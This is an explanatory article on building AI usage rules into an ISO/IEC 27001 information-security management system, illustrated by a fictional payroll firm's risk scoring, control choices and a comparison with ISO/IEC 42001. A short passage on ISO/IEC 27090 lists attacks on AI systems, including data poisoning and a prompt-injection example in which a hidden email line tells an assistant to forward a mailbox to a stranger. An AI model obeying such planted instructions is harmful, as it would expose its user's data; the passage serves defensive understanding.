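# Writing AI usage policies for information-security management standards such as ISO 27001

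## Information-security management and the use of AI at work

An AI usage policy sets out an organization's internal rules on which artificial-intelligence tools staff may use, what information they may enter, how they must check the output and who is responsible for the result. Some organizations write it as a separate document, and others add it to an existing policy. An organization with an information-security certificate has less freedom than most in writing these rules, because the certificate depends on a management system that governs where rules come from and how the organization shows that staff follow them.

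### What the management system protects

An information-security management system (ISMS) is the set of policies, processes and responsibilities an organization uses to find and manage risks to its information. A twelve-person firm has an ISMS, even without dedicated software, if its staff know which information matters, who is responsible for it, what could go wrong and what they do about it, and if they write this down and keep checking it.

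The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly set the requirements for an information-security management system (ISMS) in *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), usually cited as ISO/IEC 27001. According to the standard, an ISMS is meant to preserve the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information by managing risk, and to give outsiders confidence that the organization does this adequately. AI can damage any of these three properties of an organization's information.

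Confidentiality means that information reaches only those who may have it. Suppose a recruiter pastes eight candidates' interview notes, one of which mentions an illness, into a free chatbot under a private account to get a quick summary. The notes are now on the servers of a company with which the employer has no contract. This can breach confidentiality even if nobody at the company reads the notes, because the definition of confidential information in ISO/IEC 27002, a companion to ISO/IEC 27001 that shares the title *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), covers disclosure to unauthorized "individuals, entities or processes".

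Integrity means that information is accurate and complete. Suppose a buyer asks a chatbot to summarize a supplier contract. The summary gives the notice period as 30 days instead of 90, and the buyer copies the figure into the contract register. No information has leaked, but the register is now wrong, and a colleague who relies on it a year later will have no reason to doubt it.

Availability means that people can get information when they need it. If a support team keeps its troubleshooting notes as saved conversations in an AI chat tool, and the vendor suspends the account over a billing dispute, the team can't open its notes while customers wait on the phone.

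An AI policy needs to protect the accuracy of information as well as its confidentiality, although most people writing one think first of employees pasting secrets into a chatbot. ISO/IEC 27002 gives the example of a company's accounts, which no longer need to be kept secret once published but still need to be correct. Similarly, an employee can paste a public price list into any chatbot without harming confidentiality, but still do damage by sending a customer a wrong price from the chatbot's answer.

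### How ISO/IEC 27001 is built

The standard has ten numbered clauses and an annex. Clauses 1 to 3 are preliminary, and Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements. Clause 4 requires an organization to assess its circumstances, identify what customers, regulators and others require of it, and set the scope of its ISMS. Clause 5 requires top management to issue a security policy and assign responsibilities, among other duties. Clause 6 covers planning, in which the organization assesses its risks and decides how to address them. Clause 7 covers support, which includes resources, competence, awareness and document handling. Clause 8 requires the organization to carry out its plans. Clause 9 requires it to measure the results, audit itself and report the findings to management. Clause 10 requires it to correct what went wrong.

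An organization that claims conformity must meet all of these requirements. ISO and IEC wrote them for organizations of every type and size, and expect each organization to scale the system to its needs. A five-person consultancy, for example, must do an internal audit but can finish it in an afternoon.

Annex A, by contrast, lists 93 reference controls. A control is a measure that changes an information-security risk, such as a rule, a technical block or a review. ISO sorts the controls into four groups: 37 organizational, 8 people, 14 physical and 34 technological. Most are a single sentence long. They are numbered from 5.1 to 8.34, which confuses newcomers because some clauses have the same numbers. Clause 5.2, for example, requires a security policy, while control 5.2 concerns roles and responsibilities. Writing "Clause" or "control" before the number every time avoids this confusion.

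Under Clause 6.1.3 of ISO 27001, an organization starts from its own risks and determines which controls they call for, designing them itself or taking them from any source. It must then compare its choice with the 93 controls in Annex A to check that it hasn't overlooked one it needs. It records the outcome in a Statement of Applicability, and it may leave out any Annex A control if it justifies the omission there. Newcomers tend to mistake Annex A for a checklist of controls that they have to install.

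None of the 93 controls in Annex A of ISO 27001 mentions AI. ISO and IEC published the list in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT came out. A policy writer therefore has to base the rules on the organization's own risks first, then check them against Annex A, where the controls on acceptable use, classification, suppliers and cloud services are all relevant to AI.

The introduction to ISO/IEC 27002 explains that controls include measures that maintain a risk as well as those that modify it. A security policy on its own "can only maintain risk", while compliance with the policy can modify it. Emailing an AI usage policy to all staff therefore leaves an organization's exposure unchanged until someone changes what they paste into a chatbot.

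### The rest of the 27000 series

ISO/IEC 27002 gives guidance on the controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001. Control 5.10, on acceptable use, is one sentence in Annex A, and 27002 adds about a page of advice on how to put it into practice. It has similar advice for the other 92 controls. Organizations can be certified only against 27001, whose requirements use "shall" where the guidance in 27002 uses "should".

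ISO/IEC 27000 is the overview of the series, explaining the basic concepts and how the documents relate. ISO and IEC issued its sixth edition in July 2026, again under the title *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026). The standard identifies ISO/IEC 27005 as the guidance on managing risks, for example, and ISO/IEC 27007 as the guidance on auditing. In *ISO/IEC 27000:2026*, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) recommends it as an introduction for managers, auditors and students before they turn to 27001.

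ISO/IEC 27001 has no glossary of its own. Clause 3 refers readers to ISO/IEC 27000, and because the reference is undated, the latest edition applies. The previous edition defined the vocabulary for the whole series, but the 2026 edition is "no longer a terminology document" and keeps only the definitions needed for its own overview, which leaves a small gap. A policy writer looking for the official meaning of a term will often do better with ISO/IEC 27002, and should in any case define the important terms in the policy, where staff will see them.

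To certify an organization, an independent body audits its information-security management system against ISO/IEC 27001 and issues a certificate if the system meets the requirements. Certification is voluntary. According to ISO, organizations often seek it to assure customers, partners and regulators, and tens of thousands are now certified.

### Generative AI and how it reaches staff

Generative AI is software that produces new content, such as text, images, audio or program code, in response to a request in ordinary language. It uses a model, trained on very large amounts of existing material, that typically predicts its answer piece by piece, based on what is likely to come next. A likely answer isn't always true, so the output can read well and be wrong. People call such errors hallucinations.

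An assistant is a generative AI tool that answers requests and leaves any action to the user, whereas an agent takes actions itself, such as running code, changing files or sending messages. An accounts clerk who asks an assistant about an overdue invoice gets a draft reminder and decides whether to send it. An agent given the same job may send the reminder before she has read it.

A product's name is a poor guide to whether it is a chat assistant or an agent. The *Internal AI Use Policy* (2025) of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, cautions that vendors increasingly market their products as agentic, so its staff need to clarify how much control people keep. Settings also matter, because a chat window that only drafts emails becomes an agent when someone connects it to a mailbox and gives it permission to send.

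Staff get access to AI tools in several ways, and for a policy the route often matters more than the brand. Anyone with a browser can sign up for a chat website with a private email address. The employer then has no contract with the vendor, has no control over the settings and usually doesn't know about the use, which is the core of what security people call shadow AI. With a company-wide licence, the employer buys the accounts, signs the contract and can set, for example, how long the vendor keeps conversations. Staff can use the same product either way, so a rule that names only the product leaves unclear whether private accounts are allowed.

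AI also appears in software that the organization already has. An update may add summaries to a meeting tool or a "draft reply" button to a customer database without anyone making a purchase request. The ICO covers AI embedded in online software in its policy and asks staff who buy systems to bear in mind that AI may be a minor part of another product.

AI coding tools work inside a programmer's editor or command line, where they read source code and increasingly run commands and change files, which makes many of them agents. They can also read any passwords and access keys left in configuration files.

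### An AI usage policy and its neighbours

Organizations already have several documents that look as if they might settle questions about AI, such as whether a sales representative may paste a customer's complaint into a chatbot to get help with the reply.

The general information-security policy, which top management issues under Clause 5.2, gives overall direction and does not answer questions about specific tools such as chatbots. It contains the organization's security objectives, or a framework for setting them, and commitments to meet the applicable requirements and keep improving. Naming chatbots in it would only make it go out of date.

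Topic-specific policies sit below the overall information-security policy. The final draft of ISO/IEC 27002, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2021), defines them as intentions and direction on one subject, formally expressed by the appropriate level of management. Access control is a typical subject. An AI usage policy normally belongs at this level, and a department head may be senior enough to approve it.

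The acceptable use policy is the document most closely related to an AI policy. It implements control 5.10, under which an organization documents rules for using and handling its information and equipment, and it usually covers laptops, email and the web. Our sales representative may well find a rule there against putting customer data into unapproved online services, but this helps her only if she knows whether the chatbot is approved. An organization can simply add its AI rules to this document, since ISO/IEC 27001 does not require a separate AI policy, but many keep the two separate. The ICO lists an Acceptable Use Policy among the documents related to its AI policy, and in Wales, Carmarthenshire County Council's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) applies alongside the council's policies on information security, personal information and breach reporting. Separate documents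 are easier to update, but they can come to contradict each other, and staff will then follow whichever one suits them.

Most AI ethics principles are not rules in the ISO/IEC sense, which is a statement of what an organization requires, allows or forbids. The ICO's AI policy contains both principles and requirements. Section 3 commits staff to using AI "collaboratively, thoughtfully and transparently", and Section 4 restricts them to AI that the ICO has approved for internal use. A manager can establish whether a colleague broke the Section 4 requirement, but would have a hard time doing so for the Section 3 commitment. Principles are still worth having because they give the reasons behind the rules and help staff reason about cases nobody foresaw.

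An AI vendor's usage terms are a contract that sets out how customers may use the tool and what the vendor may do with their data. The terms might allow a sales representative to paste in a customer complaint, but she still needs her employer's permission, because they don't cover what her company has promised its customers. Whoever approves a tool has to read the terms. Other employees need a rule they can act on, and a decent AI usage policy gives them one. For example, it might let the representative put customer complaints into the company's licensed assistant, and no other tool, after she has removed the name and account number.

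### A published policy: the ICO's

Few organizations let outsiders read their internal AI rules, so the ICO's policy is a useful example. The ICO, which enforced data protection and freedom-of-information law in the UK, was fairly late to write one. It replied on 4 April 2025 to a freedom-of-information request that it had not yet produced a policy or guidance on staff use of AI (ICO, 2025). The first version followed on 5 August 2025, approved by the ICO's internal Data, AI and Automation Board.

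The policy binds all ICO employees, temporary staff and people on secondment. It also binds third parties who work with the ICO, unless their contract provides otherwise. An employee who violates it risks disciplinary action, up to dismissal.

In the foreword to the ICO's own AI use policy, chief executive Paul Arnold says one risk of AI is that staff won't have the confidence to use it, because nobody has made clear how to do so responsibly. That is a less common starting point than fear of leaks, and it explains the policy's encouraging tone. The ICO posted the policy on social media in October 2025, hoping to give companies "confidence and regulatory certainty", as MLex's *UK data watchdog shares its own AI use policy* (2025) reported. The policy offers little regulatory certainty, though, because the rules are for the ICO's own staff. A company that copies them gains a sensible template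 but no legal protection.

The ICO has revised the text three times. Version 1.2, of November 2025, added clarifications and examples, and version 1.3, of 6 March 2026, made small changes to two annexes. This is the latest public version, although the ICO had planned a review for August 2026. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (2026) announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* that a new body, the Information Commission, took over from the ICO on 30 September 2026, with the same role and powers and with Arnold as interim chief executive. The published policy still carries the ICO's name.

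The ICO didn't write the policy as an ISMS document. It lists ISO/IEC 42001, a newer standard for managing AI, among the texts the policy aligns with, but not ISO/IEC 27001. The wording also shows this, since almost every item under "Policy requirements" uses "should", which marks a recommendation in ISO's drafting. A company that borrows these sentences for a certified ISMS has to decide whether each one is mandatory.

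## What ISO 27001 requires when staff use AI

ISO/IEC 27001 does not require an AI policy, but most certified organizations need written rules on AI once their staff start using it. The standard requires an organization to assess the risks to its information, which AI use changes, and to choose controls for any risk that is too high. Those controls nearly always include documented rules on acceptable use.

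### From risk to rule

Brackwell Payroll, a fictional company with 200 employees, sells payroll software to small employers. It holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covering the development, hosting and support of that software. Its customers' records contain names, salaries, bank details and sick pay. Some of its support staff have started using free chatbots, under private accounts, to investigate errors in customers' payrolls.

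Clause 6.1.2 requires Brackwell to identify risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the information within the scope of its ISMS. For each risk, it must name a risk owner, who has authority over that risk, and estimate the consequences and the "realistic likelihood". It must then compare the result with criteria it has already set, including its criteria for accepting risks. Clause 8.2 requires a new assessment at planned intervals and whenever a significant change is proposed or occurs.

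ISO/IEC didn't define "significant", so Brackwell's security manager could argue that a few colleagues trying out a chatbot isn't a significant change. That would only delay the issue until the next scheduled assessment, which has to cover the same information. She must then either include the chatbots or record a likelihood that she knows is out of date.

Chatbots have made two old risks at Brackwell more likely, so the old risk estimates are wrong. Staff could always have emailed a payroll file to a friend who is good with spreadsheets, but few had a reason to. Now anyone who pastes the file into a chatbot gets an answer in seconds. Staff could also have given a customer a wrong explanation, and this is more likely now because a chatbot's answer sounds right whether or not it is. These changes may not apply to every organization. A warehouse crew who work with handheld scanners and have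 no browser may well be unaffected.

When Brackwell decides how to treat the risk, Clause 6.1.3 requires it to check its chosen controls against Annex A. Annex A includes control 5.10 on acceptable use, which calls for documented rules on handling information. A rule on what may go into a chatbot is one of these, so Brackwell must write it down.

This last step is the least certain. Control 5.10 belongs to Annex A, so an organization can omit it if it justifies the omission, and one that wanted no AI rules might try to treat the risk by technical means alone. It would then have to explain why people who handle confidential records need no rules for doing so, which hardly any certified organization could do credibly. An organization that includes 5.10 can't reasonably leave out of its rules a risk that its own assessment rates above its acceptable limit.

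The standard has no term for a "material" risk, so each organization's acceptance criteria determine which risks need treatment. If a risk meets those criteria, the organization can record and accept it without writing a new rule. For a risk that doesn't, a paragraph in the acceptable use policy can satisfy control 5.10 as well as a long AI policy can, provided that management approves it and staff acknowledge it, as control 5.1 requires.

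### Reasons for writing nothing new

An existing acceptable use policy may cover only part of how staff use AI, though many security managers will say theirs already deals with it. Brackwell's policy has a sentence from 2019 that forbids staff to put customer data into online services the company hasn't approved. That already forbids pasting customer data into an unapproved chatbot, and naming chatbots would only make the rule clearer. But if Brackwell buys a licensed assistant, that service is approved, and the sentence doesn't stop staff from entering salary tables, sick notes or bank details. It also covers only what staff put into a tool, so it doesn't stop a support agent from sending a customer a wrong answer from the assistant.

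ISMS.online's *Control 5.10, Acceptable Use of Information and Other Associated Assets* paraphrases the ISO/IEC guidance on this control. A topic-specific policy should set out expected and unacceptable behaviour, permitted and prohibited uses, and the monitoring the organization carries out. A security manager can test an old policy against this guidance by listing the ways staff use AI and checking whether the policy makes clear if each one is allowed. If it does, she can keep the wording and update only the risk assessment, which she has to do in any case.

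A total ban on AI is itself a rule that Brackwell would have to document and implement like any other, and it may not remove the risk. *The Shadow AI Catch-22* (2026), published by DNV, which provides cybersecurity services, argues that bans only drive AI use out of sight. It cites an MIT study in which 40% of companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, while workers at over 90% of the companies reported regular use of personal AI tools. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a similar warning in September 2026. CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’* reports the agency's finding that employees often turn to unauthorized tools because the approved ones don't meet their needs, or because policies are unclear or too restrictive. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, the agency also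 cited Microsoft research in which 71% of UK employees had used AI tools that their employer hadn't approved.

These figures support a weaker conclusion than DNV draws from them. A company without a subscription hasn't necessarily banned AI, and none of the figures compares staff under a ban with staff who are free to choose. A ban may well reduce use, but it can't eliminate it, since an employee can photograph a screen and use AI on her own phone, where the company's network filters can't stop her. A firm that bans AI therefore still has to estimate and accept the remaining risk, and it has given up one of the better ways of lowering that risk, offering staff a tool they would rather use. It also has to decide what the ban covers, now that ordinary office software includes AI summaries.

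A small firm may object that it hardly uses AI. Almost half of businesses said AI was not currently relevant to them in the UK government's yearly survey, DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which was conducted from August to December 2025. Medium-sized and large businesses were more likely to be adopting it, according to the industry association techUK's *Government publish the Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/2026*, which also reports the first figure. Only 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and only 24% of those had security measures in place for its risks, according to *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, a summary for Northern Ireland's businesses.

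However, the survey relied on organizations' own reports, and the people who answered may not have known about colleagues using AI in a browser. In *Manage unapproved AI use*, the Australian government advises employers to assume that some staff are probably using AI without the employer's knowledge, whether or not there is a policy.

ISO/IEC 27001 has no exemption for small organisations, but a low risk is an acceptable assessment result. For example, the owner of a certified six-person firm that shreds other companies' paper archives might ask everyone over lunch how they use AI, learn that one of them plans holidays with a chatbot, and sign a record that the risk is low. She has to ask, but she needs no AI rule unless a later assessment finds something different.

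### Scoring the risk at Brackwell

Brackwell has to do more. Its assessment describes the risk as an employee pasting customer payroll records into a personal chatbot account. The firm rates impact and likelihood from 1 to 5, multiplies the two and accepts any risk that scores 8 or less. ISO 27001 requires only that repeated assessments give consistent, valid and comparable results, so Brackwell could instead use a scale of high, medium and low if it defined those terms. All the numbers that follow are illustrative.

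Brackwell rates the impact of the risk at 4, which on its scale means serious harm to the people in the records, a report to the regulator and the loss of some customers. It rates the likelihood at 4, meaning "probably within the next year". The score is 4 × 4 = 16, which is above the firm's acceptance limit of 8, so it has to act.

The company buys a licence for an AI assistant so that support staff have a legitimate way to get help. It adds a rule to the acceptable use policy that customer records never go into private accounts. Its developers add an export to the support console that replaces names and bank details with dummy values, since most payroll errors have nothing to do with whose payroll it is. Data-loss software on company laptops blocks staff from pasting payroll files into unapproved sites. The support team also gets a half-hour training session based on old support tickets.

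The controls reduce the likelihood, which Brackwell lowers to 2, meaning "once every few years". The impact stays at 4, because the harm is the same once real salaries are on an outsider's server. The new score is 4 × 2 = 8, exactly on the limit.

Clause 6.1.3 then requires the risk owner to approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk. At Brackwell this is the director of customer operations, because she decides how support staff work and what tools they get, while the security manager can only advise. Her dated signature beside the score of 8 is enough of a record. But that score assumes every control is running. If the data-loss software doesn't go live until March, the actual score until then might be 4 × 3 = 12. That is over the limit, and she can accept it only if the firm's criteria allow temporary exceptions.

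These scores are useful for ranking risks, but a 16 isn't twice as bad as an 8, because the levels are labels rather than measured amounts. A minor nuisance that happens roughly monthly might score 2 × 4 = 8, the same as a rare leak of salaries, though customers would not consider them equally serious.

The likelihood of 4 also rests on thin evidence. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports that 27% of government professionals use AI tools their organization hasn't sanctioned, compared with the 71% in Microsoft's research. The two figures cover different groups, and both count any unapproved use, such as rewording an email, so neither shows how many people paste in customer data. Brackwell's security manager could use the same evidence to justify a 3 or a 5.

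The drop from 4 to 2 assumes that the controls prevent about four in every five pastings of real records. Suppose that 35 people work in support and that each independently has a 5% chance of pasting in a real record in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95³⁵, or about 83%, which fits "probably within the next year". If each person's chance falls to 1%, the figure becomes 1 − 0.99³⁵, or about 30%, which is roughly once in three years. The result also depends on headcount. If all 200 employees handled payroll records, the same 1% each would put the chance of at least one incident at 87%.

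When the director signs, nobody at Brackwell knows whether the controls are that good. The firm can find out only afterwards, for example by counting blocked attempts and surveying staff anonymously.

### The Statement of Applicability entry

Brackwell then records its controls in the Statement of Applicability. The statement must give the reason for including each control, record whether the firm has implemented it, and justify any omissions. Many organizations keep the statement as a spreadsheet with a row for every control. At Brackwell, the chatbot risk is number 31 in the risk register and affects five rows. The sixth row below shows an excluded control for comparison.

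| Control | Included | Justification | Implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.10 Acceptable use | Yes | Risk 31. Rule on private accounts in the acceptable use policy | Yes |
| 5.23 Cloud services | Yes | Risk 31. Company licence for an assistant | Yes |
| 6.3 Awareness and training | Yes | Risk 31. Session for support staff | Yes |
| 8.11 Data masking | Yes | Risk 31. Masked export in the support console | Yes |
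| 8.12 Data leakage prevention | Yes | Risk 31. Blocks payroll files on unapproved sites | No, due in March |
| 8.30 Outsourced development | No | Brackwell's own employees write all its software | n/a |

Most of these rows existed before anyone at Brackwell used a chatbot, so the firm only had to add a reason to them. The risk number lets a reader trace each rule to the risk that led to it.

The laptop block fits better under control 8.12 than under control 8.23, web filtering. Control 8.12 covers measures against leaks from systems and devices that handle sensitive information. ISO/IEC worded 8.23 around exposure to malicious content, and a chatbot's website is not malicious.

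### Whether the 2022 controls are enough

Brackwell found an existing control for everything it wanted to do, and the consultancy 27kay expects the same for most organizations. Its *ISO 27001 and AI* matches thirteen Annex A controls to AI, from the asset inventory to data masking, and concludes that organizations don't need a separate framework to manage AI security risks. It recommends ISO/IEC 42001, the newer standard for managing AI, mainly for companies that develop models, build AI into their products or use it for high-risk decisions. Few-Wiegratz (2026), in *ISO/IEC 27002:2022 Guide*, reports that auditors already interpret existing controls, including those on cloud services, deletion and monitoring, as covering AI. That is a vendor's impression of audit practice and doesn't bind any auditor.

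The controls can be applied to AI use because they are so general. A requirement to have rules for handling information applies to a chatbot as readily as to a fax machine. The controls cover wrong answers less well. Control 8.16 requires an organization to monitor its systems for anomalous behaviour, but a chatbot can misstate a tax rule while behaving normally. None of the 93 controls specifically requires a person to check a text for accuracy before relying on it.

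#### The revision of ISO/IEC 27002

SC 27, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information security, has started to revise ISO/IEC 27002, the source of the Annex A controls. The project record at Serbia's standards institute, ISS's *ISO/IEC PWI 27002* (2026), shows a registration date of 11 June 2026 and the earliest stage code, 00.00.

*Generic infosec controls* (2026), a committee member's post on the website of the consultancy IsecT, describes the opening round. The editors asked the committee's roughly 800 experts whether the current set of controls has gaps and whether it needs new ones. About 4% replied, with 46 pages of comments. AI governance and security was among the most popular suggestions, along with post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The thirty or so respondents don't decide what the committee will adopt, and "AI governance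 and security" is a topic, not yet a control that anyone could implement. The author and one other expert objected that the committee should identify new risks before it adds new controls. ISO/IEC 27001 likewise requires Brackwell to identify its risks before it adds controls.

The committee planned to discuss the replies at the end of September 2026, ask the experts further questions and consider their answers in March 2027. Drafting would then take several years. In an earlier post, *Losing faith in ISO27k* (2026), the same author guessed that the new edition would come out in 2029 or 2030.

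ISO (2026) told its committees in May that, from 5 October 2026, it would cancel any preliminary item that didn't reach the proposal stage within 24 months. After that, a project has 36 months to reach approval, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. If the first period starts in June 2026, the committee could take until about mid-2032. *Updated ISO/IEC Directives* (2026), also on the IsecT site, predicts that the tighter deadlines will make some standards less mature because experts will run out of time to settle their comments.

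The change would affect certified organizations later still, because Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 takes its controls from ISO/IEC 27002, and ISO and IEC would have to update Annex A too. Certified organizations would then get time to switch. Last time they had three years after the 2022 edition was published, until a deadline that Few-Wiegratz gives as 31 October 2025. On a similar schedule, Brackwell's auditors could still be using the current 93 controls in the early 2030s.

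#### What ISO/IEC 27090 covers

One new standard in the 27000 series, ISO/IEC 27090, does deal with AI. ISO and IEC published it on 14 October 2026, and it covers security threats specific to AI systems, for organizations that develop or use them (ISS, *ISO/IEC 27090:2026*, 2026). According to IsecT's reference page, *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard describes at least a dozen kinds of attack, with about a page on what each one is, what it can lead to, and how to detect and mitigate it.

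In data poisoning, an attacker inserts false material into a model's training data. In evasion, an attacker crafts an input that fools a system already in use, such as an invoice altered to get past a fraud filter. Other attackers steal the model, or work out whether a particular person's record was in its training data. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI will process. For example, an email might contain a line, invisible to the recipient, telling her AI assistant to forward her mailbox to a stranger.

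Brackwell's support agent is not carrying out any of these attacks. The chatbot works as its vendor intended, and the records leave the company because she sent them while trying to help. According to IsecT's commentary, ISO/IEC 27090 mainly covers deliberate attacks that affect the owner of an AI system, and largely leaves out accidents and insiders. In *AI security standard 27090* (2026), written before the standard was published, IsecT's blogger notes that work on it began in 2022 and admits to being unsure why the focus stayed so narrow. A policy writer won't find rules in the standard on what staff may paste into a chatbot.

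It could still be useful elsewhere at Brackwell. Developers who want to add an AI feature to the payroll product have good reason to read it, as does whoever decides whether the company's assistant may process incoming customer email, since prompt injection would reach ordinary staff through that email. It might lead to one rule in the usage policy, for example that an employee must approve any action before an agent takes it in response to an outside message.

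#### Old controls and slow standards

*Losing faith in ISO27k*, written by someone with thirty years of involvement with these standards, is much gloomier than 27kay's assessment. It argues that the committee fixes the technical content of a revision within about the first year and spends the remaining years on wording and consensus. Anything new after mid-2027 would then probably miss the next edition of ISO/IEC 27002, which would be two or three years out of date when published. The paper's example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software vulnerabilities. With AI able to find and exploit flaws within hours or days, an organization can't wait years for advice on responding faster.

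The author proposes keeping the management system, with its direction from the top and its oversight, but deleting Annex A and the Statement of Applicability from ISO/IEC 27001. ISO/IEC 27002 would shrink to an introduction that refers readers to smaller standards, which specialists could update more quickly.

The complaint about delay is convincing for technical guidance. ISO advice on chatbots drafted in early 2023 would probably have little on agents and would serve a security engineer badly today. Usage rules go out of date more slowly. A rule against putting customers' payroll records into private accounts would have been right in 2023 and still is, and control 5.10 was a sufficient basis for it. 27kay therefore has the stronger argument on usage rules. Deleting the Statement of Applicability would also be a loss for AI rules in particular, because at a firm like Brackwell that document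 connects a rule about chatbots with the risk behind it.

Clause 6.1.3 lets an organization design its own controls, so Brackwell doesn't have to wait for SC 27. Brackwell adds a row to its Statement of Applicability and numbers it B1 to show that the control doesn't come from Annex A. Under B1, a support agent compares any explanation drafted by AI with the customer's figures before sending it. However, Brackwell's auditor has no ISO text to check B1 against, and another payroll firm will word its version differently.

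## What other standards and laws add

Brackwell had to design its own control, B1, for checking explanations drafted by AI. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), usually cited as ISO/IEC 42001, sets the requirements for an AI management system and includes something close to B1. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the standard without changes, and its Annex B suggests "involving human reviewers to check the outputs". An organization that adopts 42001 has to consider that suggestion but may decide against it.

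ISO 42001 and the American frameworks discussed below are voluntary. A firm like Brackwell would typically adopt one because a large customer wants it. The EU's AI Act is mandatory for the companies it covers.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 protects

ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risks from AI systems, whereas ISO/IEC 27001 protects information. Clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organization to assess the possible consequences for "the organization, individuals and societies". Harm to people can count under ISO/IEC 27001 too, as it did when Brackwell rated a leak of salaries at 4, but only if it results from a failure of information security.

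ISO 42001 and ISO 27001 have very similar structures, including an Annex A of controls and a Statement of Applicability. Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* notes that organizations can also be certified to 42001. ISO describes it as suitable for any entity that develops, provides or uses AI products, so a firm that only buys chatbot licences is eligible.

Annex A of 42001 has 38 controls. The standard differs from 27001 in some small ways. Its Statement of Applicability has to justify including or excluding each control but, unlike 27001's, doesn't have to record whether the organization has implemented it. "Designated management" approves the remaining risk, instead of a risk owner. Brackwell could keep one spreadsheet for both standards if it kept the "Implemented" column and designated its risk owners as the approvers.

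The biggest addition is the AI system impact assessment in Clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001. The organization must assess and document how an AI system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, and use the result in its risk assessment.

### Screening job applicants under both standards

Suppose Brackwell buys a tool that scores applications for support jobs. When 300 people apply for one vacancy, the recruiter interviews the 60 with the highest scores. Under ISO 27001, the security manager would ask where the vendor stores the applications, who can see them, whether anyone could tamper with a score and what happens if the service is down. Suppose she gets good answers.

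Some months later the recruiter notices that hardly any of the people she interviews have a career gap. She counts and finds that 56 of the 240 applicants with unbroken employment got an interview (23%), compared with 4 of the 60 with a gap (7%). Many of those 60 were parents or people who had been ill. The vendor had trained the tool on records of past hires, few of whom had career gaps.

Nobody leaked, altered or lost any information, and the tool calculated and stored each score as its vendor designed it to. One could argue that a score which undervalues a good candidate is inaccurate and therefore a failure of integrity, but none of the 27001 controls would have led Brackwell to compare the two groups.

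Under 42001, Brackwell would have had to look into this before it started. Introducing the tool is a significant change to its use of AI, so Clause 8.4 calls for an impact assessment. Under the guidance in Annex B, the firm should consider whether a system affects people's "legal position or life opportunities", as a hiring tool does, and it can also examine fairness. Control A.5.3 requires Brackwell to keep the results for a defined period. Control A.5.5 also requires it to assess effects on society, though a paragraph might be enough for a single employer's hiring. If Brackwell has done a data protection impact assessment, it can reuse that where it covers the same questions.

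However, ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specify how unequal the results may be. Each organization sets its own AI risk criteria, so Brackwell could in principle document a gap of 23% to 7% and accept it. An auditor could challenge criteria that ignored the law, because the AI policy must commit the organization to meeting applicable requirements, which would include discrimination law. The auditor would find it much harder to challenge the firm for accepting a gap that the law allows.

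The assessment might produce a usage-policy rule requiring recruiters to score applications only with the approved tool, read a sample of the low-scoring ones for every vacancy, and overrule scores that look wrong.

### The controls on policy, use and third parties

The "AI policy" in ISO 42001 is a high-level document that is easy to confuse with an AI usage policy. Clause 5.2 requires top management to establish one that suits the organization's purpose, provides a framework for setting AI objectives, and includes commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving. It is a counterpart to the general information-security policy. It could fit on one page and would give a support agent little guidance on what she may paste into a chatbot.

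Three controls in group A.2 add detail to this. A.2.2, *AI policy*, requires the organization to document a policy for developing or using AI systems. A.2.3, *Alignment with other organizational policies*, requires it to work out which of its other policies are affected. A.2.4, *Review of the AI policy*, requires reviews at planned intervals and as needed in between. The guidance on A.2.2 adds a process for handling exceptions, which is worth copying into a usage policy. Without that process, a developer who wants to try an unapproved coding tool for a week can only break the rule or drop the idea.

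The rules for staff belong mainly under group A.9. Control A.9.2, *Processes for responsible use of AI systems*, requires the organization to define and document those processes, which might cover required approvals and approved sources, according to the guidance. The guidance also allows an organization to incorporate its existing policies, so Brackwell can reuse its own. Control A.9.3, *Objectives for responsible use of AI system*, requires documented objectives, such as fairness, reliability and accessibility. Clause 6.2 calls for measurable objectives where practicable, so Brackwell might choose fairness in hiring and compare interview rates every quarter.

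ISO 42001's control A.9.4, *Intended use of the AI system*, may affect staff most directly. It requires an organization to ensure that people use a system in line with its intended uses and documentation. If a recruiter at Brackwell pastes 300 applications into the company's licensed assistant and asks for the best 60, this might be fine under ISO 27001, provided the contract and the classification rules allow that kind of data. Under A.9.4, Brackwell must also check whether the assistant is meant for ranking people, and general-purpose chat tools often come with no instructions for doing so.

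Group A.10 covers third parties. Control A.10.2, *Allocating responsibilities*, requires the organization to divide duties between itself, its suppliers, its customers and others. A.10.3, *Suppliers*, requires a process for ensuring that what it buys fits its own approach to responsible AI. The supplier controls in 27001 deal with information security. Under A.10, Brackwell would also need to settle who tests the screening tool for unequal results and who answers a rejected applicant's complaint. The guidance tells organizations to require corrective action from a supplier whose system has unacceptable effects. A firm of 200 people is unlikely to get that from a large software vendor, and its realistic choices may be to switch the feature off or leave the vendor.

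A.10.4, *Customers*, requires the organization to consider its customers' expectations and needs. This matters in Brackwell's support team, because some employers may not want an AI tool to process questions about their staff's pay. It has little to do with recruitment.

Anyone who cites these controls should copy the titles from the standard itself. Even a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) document that maps 42001 to NIST's own framework lists B.2.2 as "AI policy" in one row and, wrongly, as "Customers" in another. The guidance on customers is B.10.4. NIST also worked from the final draft of the standard, not the published edition.

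### Frameworks from the United States

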